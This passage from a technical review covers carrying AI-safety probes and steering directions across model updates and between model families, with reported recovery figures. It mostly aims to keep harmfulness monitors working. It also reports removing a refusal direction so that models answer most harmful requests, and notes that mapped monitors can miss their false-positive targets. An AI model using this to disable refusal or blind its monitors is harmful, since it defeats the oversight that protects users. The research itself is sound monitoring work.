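Let each row of X be the old model's activation on one prompt and each row of X′ the successor's activation on the same prompt, with the averages μ and μ′ already subtracted. Ridge regression picks the matrix B that minimises

‖X − X′B‖² + λ‖B‖²

and the solution is

B = (X′ᵀX′ + λI)⁻¹ X′ᵀX

The first term is the error in predicting the old activations. The second term keeps the entries of B small, and λ sets how strongly. The second term is needed because B has 16.8 million entries when the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and a few thousand prompts can't determine them all.

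Orthogonal Procrustes minimises the same error but allows only rotations and reflections. If UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of X′ᵀX, the best such matrix is Q = UVᵀ. It preserves every length and angle, so it can undo a rotation but not a stretch.

Either map turns a new activation x′ into (x′ − μ′)B + μ, which the old probe then scores. Both steps are linear, so they combine into one linear probe with weights Bw, and the repaired probe takes no more compute to run than the old one. A steering vector has to be mapped from the old model to the new one, which requires a map fitted in that direction.

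Suppose an update rotates two-dimensional activations by 37°, slightly more than the largest rotation that Tsatsos measured, and the probe reads only the first dimension:

| Prompt | Old activation | Old score | New activation | Frozen probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (2, 2) | 2 | (0.4, 2.8) | 0.4 |
| Harmless | (1, −1) | 1 | (1.4, −0.2) | 1.4 |

The frozen probe now ranks the two prompts the wrong way round. Two other prompts, whose labels nobody knows, had activations of (5, 0) and (0, 5) in the old model and (4, 3) and (−3, 4) in the new one. Only one matrix takes both pairs back:

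(a, b) → (0.8a + 0.6b, −0.6a + 0.8b)

It also returns the harmful prompt to (2, 2) and the harmless one to (1, −1), so their scores are 2 and 1 again.

### Duan's repair test

Duan tested this on 216 cells, 54 for each of the four probe tasks, across three fine-tunes. All the probes at a given layer of an updated model shared one map, which was fitted on prompts separate from the test prompts. The paper doesn't give the fitting method.

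In 105 cells, the probe had not degraded enough to need repair. The map repaired the probe in the other 111, so Duan never needed the more demanding options, such as refitting on a few labels or retraining completely. Of those 111 probes, 51 were for personal information, 27 for harmfulness, 24 for high stakes and 9 for refusal-compliance.

A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. The second condition is lenient, since a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.69 and came back to 0.71 would pass after recovering only 8% of its loss. The typical repair recovered much more. The personal-information probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 from an original AUC of 0.855, and the best label-free results brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861. Harmfulness probes ended slightly above their original AUC.

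Duan also tried two maps that should fail. One was a random rotation, and the other was fitted on shuffled pairs, which matched each prompt's new activation with a different prompt's old one. The probes did far worse with either map than with no repair. The benefit therefore comes from matching the two models' activations on the same prompts.

*Fighting the Drift*, the anonymous submission on OLMo-3 and Qwen3, also aligned activations without labels, but with less consistent results. According to Shire and Kim, this closed much of the gap to a refitted probe, but the aligned probe sometimes levelled off below the refitted one and sometimes did worse than the frozen one.

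### Moving tools between eleven models

A successor starts from its predecessor's weights, so a map between the two has relatively little to correct. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*. They tried to move tools between all 110 ordered pairs of 11 chat models, which came from five families and had 1 to 72 billion parameters. Most of these models differ in width and depth, so the tools often couldn't be applied without a map.

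They moved three tools, all built from differences of means:

- A refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, which they added to the target model's activations to make it refuse harmless requests.
- A correctness direction from 50 labelled multiple-choice questions, which scores each candidate answer. They tested it on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions.
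- A sentiment probe from 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews.

For each pair, they fitted a ridge map from the source model's activations to the target's, applied it to the source's activations on the tool's defining prompts, and rebuilt the tool from the results. Recovery is the moved tool's effect as a share of the effect of the target's own tool, as in the earlier formula for steering vectors.

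| Map fitted on | Refusal recovered | ARC gain recovered | TruthfulQA gain recovered | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus unlabelled prompts like those the tool reads | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| School mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
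| Ordinary questions, but moving a random direction | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

The target's own sentiment probe scored 89.5%. Recovery can be negative for the two question sets because it is measured relative to the score the model gets by picking its most likely answer, and a random direction scores lower.

Mapping a refusal direction required only a few extra prompts. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions to the ordinary questions raised recovery from 54% to 102%, averaged over five random draws. Recovery was at least 80% in 97% of the 500 runs, and 44% in the worst run. In one example, Armstrong and colleagues applied a refusal direction from Qwen2.5-7B to Llama-3.1-70B and asked it to name three jobs related to computer programming. The direction had no effect when the map was fitted on ordinary questions alone, but the model refused when the added instructions were included.

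The 102% slightly flatters the method, because it applies at one strength per target, chosen so that the target's own direction works there. Over the whole range of strengths, in a single run, recovery was 95% with the added prompts and 67% without. (Mistral-7B refuses too rarely to serve as a target, so the refusal results cover 100 pairs.)

Removing refusal transferred less completely. When Armstrong and colleagues moved a direction at one layer and projected it out everywhere, recovery was 71% with ordinary questions and 82% with the added prompts. When they fitted a separate map and moved a separate direction at every layer, recovery rose to 101%. The models still refused 9% of harmful requests, compared with 8% with their own directions. A map that repairs a safety tool can also help someone remove a safety behaviour, although anyone with the access to do this could compute the target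 model's own direction instead.

### Why a map needs data where the tool works

The map fitted on mathematics problems was useless, although most of the models can handle both mathematics and harmful requests. To see why, suppose the unlabelled prompts in the two-dimensional example had varied only along the old model's second dimension. The fitting data would then contain no information about the first dimension, and the ridge penalty would set that part of the map to zero. The map would send the harmful prompt to (0, 2) and the harmless one to (0, −1). The probe reads the first dimension, so it would score both zero.

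Armstrong and colleagues turn this into a number that needs no labels from the target. They write the source tool as δ, the difference between the average activations of its two classes. (This is a different δ from the average difference between two models.) Now X holds the source's activations on the fitting prompts and Y the target's. The ridge map is

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

Suppose the target's activations really are a linear function of the source's, so that Y = XA apart from noise. The target's own tool is then δA. The moved tool is

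δW = δSA, where S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀX

The two would agree if S were the identity matrix. To see what S does, split δ into components along the principal directions of the fitting data. If the data have a total squared length of s along one of these directions, S multiplies that component of δ by s/(s + λ). The factor is near 1 where the prompts vary a lot and 0 where they don't vary at all. The coverage score is the share of the tool's length that survives:

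c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖

For example, a tool might have components of 3 and 4 along two such directions, with λ = 1. If s is 99 along the first and 0.25 along the second, the factors are 0.99 and 0.2, and the tool shrinks from (3, 4) to (2.97, 0.8). Its length falls from 5 to 3.08, so c = 0.62. If added prompts raise the second s to 19, the second factor rises to 0.95 and c rises to 0.96.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that the angle θ between the expected moved tool and the target's own tool satisfies

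sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

where κ is at least 1 and depends on how strongly A shrinks this tool compared with other directions. In the best case, κ = 1, a coverage of 0.88 allows an angle of up to 28° and a coverage of 0.995 allows less than 6°. Those were the average coverages for refusal without and with all the available task prompts. If κ is 3, the bound at 0.88 is above 1 and guarantees nothing.

Across more than 16,000 runs, higher coverage went with higher recovery, with rank correlations from 0.45 for sentiment to 0.71 for ARC. Refusal runs with a coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%. But coverage mostly distinguishes good data for fitting the map from bad. For a fixed map, it did not predict which pairs of models would do well on refusal. Coverage values also aren't comparable between tools. With the ordinary questions, refusal had a coverage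 of 0.88 and a recovery of 54%, while TruthfulQA had a coverage of 0.64 and a recovery of 77%.

The text used to fit the map needs to match the tool's inputs in format as well as subject. The ordinary questions already included 600 from ARC, yet the ARC tool recovered only 16% of its gain, because its inputs are questions followed by a candidate answer and the map was fitted on questions alone. Someone repairing a probe for chat messages should therefore fit the map on messages in the same template, using activations from the same tokens.

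The same logic explains earlier reports that maps between models fail on new subjects. A map fitted on one kind of text explained 48% of the variance on new examples of that kind, but on the other eight kinds its predictions were far worse than using their average activation. A single map fitted on all nine kinds explained 47%.

Coverage matters slightly differently for a successor. Ridge regression removes any direction along which it has no data, while a frozen probe would have kept reading that direction, perhaps quite accurately. This could be how a repair ends up worse than no repair. One remedy would be to penalise B's distance from the identity matrix instead of B's size, which would leave directions without data unchanged.

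### From base models to their chat versions

Armstrong and colleagues also moved the correctness and sentiment tools between chat models and four base models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B v0.3. Going from each base model to its own chat version, the results were:

| Tool | Map fitted on ordinary questions | With unlabelled task prompts added |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness on ARC | 44% | 80% |
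| Correctness on TruthfulQA | 85% | 99% |
| Sentiment | 90% | 101% |

Recovery with task prompts was 93% to 101% for TruthfulQA and sentiment, and 61% to 92% for ARC, across all the combinations tested, including moves from chat to base models and between different base models. The 61% comes from moves between two base models.

Each figure in the table averages four pairs in one run, so the 80% is rough. The mapped tools worked well on chat versions, but the paper doesn't compare them with the old tools applied directly, which was possible because a base model and its chat version have the same number of dimensions. The results therefore don't show how much the map helped. They also don't cover refusal, because base models don't refuse reliably.

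A change in behaviour is not enough to show that a mapping has carried over a specific direction. Armstrong and colleagues report that Syed (2026) used ridge regression to map a misalignment direction across four model families. The mapped direction changed behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much. Poor coverage can't fully explain this, because it would weaken the mapped direction without making random ones effective. In Armstrong and colleagues' refusal test, random directions did almost nothing, so the high recovery figures from that test are much better evidence that the mapping carried over something specific.

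### A realigned probe can still have the wrong threshold

Duan judged repairs by AUC. Shire and Kim instead checked whether a realigned probe with its old threshold returned to its target false-positive rate of 1%. They fitted ridge and Procrustes maps on stored benign prompts and counted the tests in which the rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5:

| Test set | Ridge map | Procrustes map |
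|---|---|---|
| First-phase updates, all from base models | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Second-phase updates, mostly between chat models | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Fine-tunes of Mistral-7B | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

All the realigned probes met Duan's AUC criteria, but the frozen probes had met them too, so this experiment can't show whether the maps repair AUC.

Ridge regression may be missing the target because it shrinks its predictions. A thousand prompts can't cover a space of several thousand dimensions, and the ridge penalty pulls poorly covered components towards the average. In the earlier example, an alarm threshold of 2.33 flagged 1% of benign prompts. If the map reduced the standard deviation of their scores from 1 to 0.8, only 0.18% would exceed the threshold. If the harmful scores shrank towards the same point, the alarm would also catch fewer harmful prompts.

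Procrustes can't shrink activations, which could explain its better results, but this hasn't been established. Shire and Kim predicted how much each map would change the spread of the scores, and their prediction failed. Which map came closer to the target also depended on the probe's penalty on large weights.

Shire and Kim also tried a simpler repair, which recomputes the average and spread of each dimension on the new model and leaves the probe's weights unchanged. It doesn't need matching activations from the old model. On the probe's original training prompts, half of them harmful, this brought the false-positive rate to between 1.01 and 1.71 times its target in the nine first-phase tests. On traffic that was 1% harmful, the rate was 5 to 24 times its target. The average of mostly benign prompts is closer to the benign side than the average used in training the probe, so every prompt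 scores as more harmful.

### Probes designed to move

Another way to avoid the coordinate problem is to describe each prompt by its similarity to other prompts. Bakker and Louizos choose a fixed set of k anchor prompts and replace a prompt's activation with its k angles to the anchors' activations:

rᵢ(x) = arccos[ g(x)·g(aᵢ) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(aᵢ)‖) ]

Here aᵢ is the i-th anchor, and g joins the activations from all layers into one long vector. An ordinary linear probe then takes the list of angles as input. Rotating the activation space doesn't change the angles, as long as the anchors rotate too. In the two-dimensional example, the harmful prompt at (2, 2) makes an angle of 45° with an anchor at (1, 0). After the update, the prompt is at (0.4, 2.8) and the anchor is at (0.8, 0.6), and the angle is still 45°. The length of the list also doesn't depend on the model's width or depth.

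Using 300 to 600 anchors, Bakker and Louizos found that a probe trained on one model and applied unchanged to another kept, on average, 85% to 99% of its above-chance AUC in tests of trivia, safety and mathematics. They chose which model's probe to use based on labels from the other source models, without any labels from the target. Ordinary probes scored at chance on the trivia tasks when moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, although the two models have the same dimensions.

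The average includes some total failures. On one version of TruthfulQA, every probe moved to Llama-3.2-3B scored near chance, although a probe trained on that model could recover the information. A probe that predicts whether a mathematics solution will be correct scored 0.52 when moved to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, while one trained on that model scored about 0.79. An operator without labelled examples from the new model might not notice such failures.

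On the refusal fine-tunes of Qwen2.5 described earlier, anchored probes that combined six layers lost 0.033 to 0.042 of AUC on the 3-billion-parameter model and at most 0.012 on the 7-billion-parameter one. These losses were less than half of what ordinary probes lost on the smaller model and at most about a fifth on the larger one. Bakker and Louizos got these results with the anchors' original activations, and recomputing the anchors on the updated model made the probes worse in several cases, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from the anchors rotating with the model. Much of it may come from combining six layers, since anchored probes that read a single layer did worse than ordinary ones on the larger model. A comparison with an ordinary probe that reads the same six layers would settle this.

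Leask and Al Moubayed's *Probing by Analogy* takes a related approach. It rewrites a probe's direction as a weighted sum of a few activations:

w ≈ c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₘxₘ

To move the probe, one runs the same m prompts through the new model and replaces the old activations in the sum with the new ones, keeping the weights fixed. If the update rotated the activation space, the rebuilt direction rotates with it. A difference of means is already a sum of this form, with positive weights for one class and negative weights for the other, so recomputing a refusal direction from its original prompts is the same operation with more terms.

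SAEs are harder to move because they both take in and output activations, so the encoder needs a map from the new model to the old one and the decoder needs a map in the opposite direction. Armstrong and colleagues did not test SAEs. At NeurIPS 2025, Chen and colleagues presented model stitching, a method that uses learned linear maps to transfer an SAE's weights between models. They report that starting further training from the transferred weights reduced training compute by up to 50%. If the new model has the same dimensions as the old one, training can start from the old SAE without any map.

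### Mapping compared with refitting

| Method | What it needs from the new model | Labels needed | What it needs from before the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit the probe | Activations on a few hundred labelled prompts | Yes, but old prompt labels remain valid | The labelled prompts |
| Realignment map | Activations on prompts that cover the tool's task | None | The old model or its stored activations, and the tool |
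| Anchored probe | Activations from several layers | None | A probe built on anchors, with the anchors' activations |
| Probe as a sum of activations | Activations on the prompts in the sum | None | Those prompts and their weights |
| Stitched SAE | Activations for fitting maps and further training | None | The old model and its SAE |

Fitting the map rarely takes less compute than refitting the probe. It requires running prompts through both models and solving a much larger regression than the probe's. Refitting the probe uses only the new model, and the logistic regression takes seconds.

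Armstrong and colleagues compared moved tools with new ones built on the target from the same number of prompts:

| Tool | Prompts | Moved, without target labels | New, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 16 per class | 103% | 97% |
| ARC | 10 questions | 44% | 70% |
| ARC | 200 questions | 88% | 109% |
| TruthfulQA | 10 questions | 91% | 96% |
| Sentiment, relative to the target's own probe | 10 reviews | −3.6 points | −12.7 points |
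| Sentiment, relative to the target's own probe | 25 reviews | −3.7 points | −2.5 points |

New tools did better on both question sets, and the moved sentiment probe lost its lead once the new probe was trained on 25 labelled reviews. For refusal, the comparison is nearly even, and calling the prompts "unlabelled" means little, because anyone who deliberately collects 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts already knows which are which and can use them to compute the target model's own refusal direction.

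Mapping is most useful when no valid labels are available for the new model. The original training data may be confidential or lost, for example, while the old probe and the old model remain. Labels may also describe a model's replies, so refitting the probe would require someone to judge new ones. The operator can instead run both models on the same stored replies and fit the map without judging any of them. One map per layer can then repair every probe that reads that layer, provided the fitting prompts cover all the probes' tasks.
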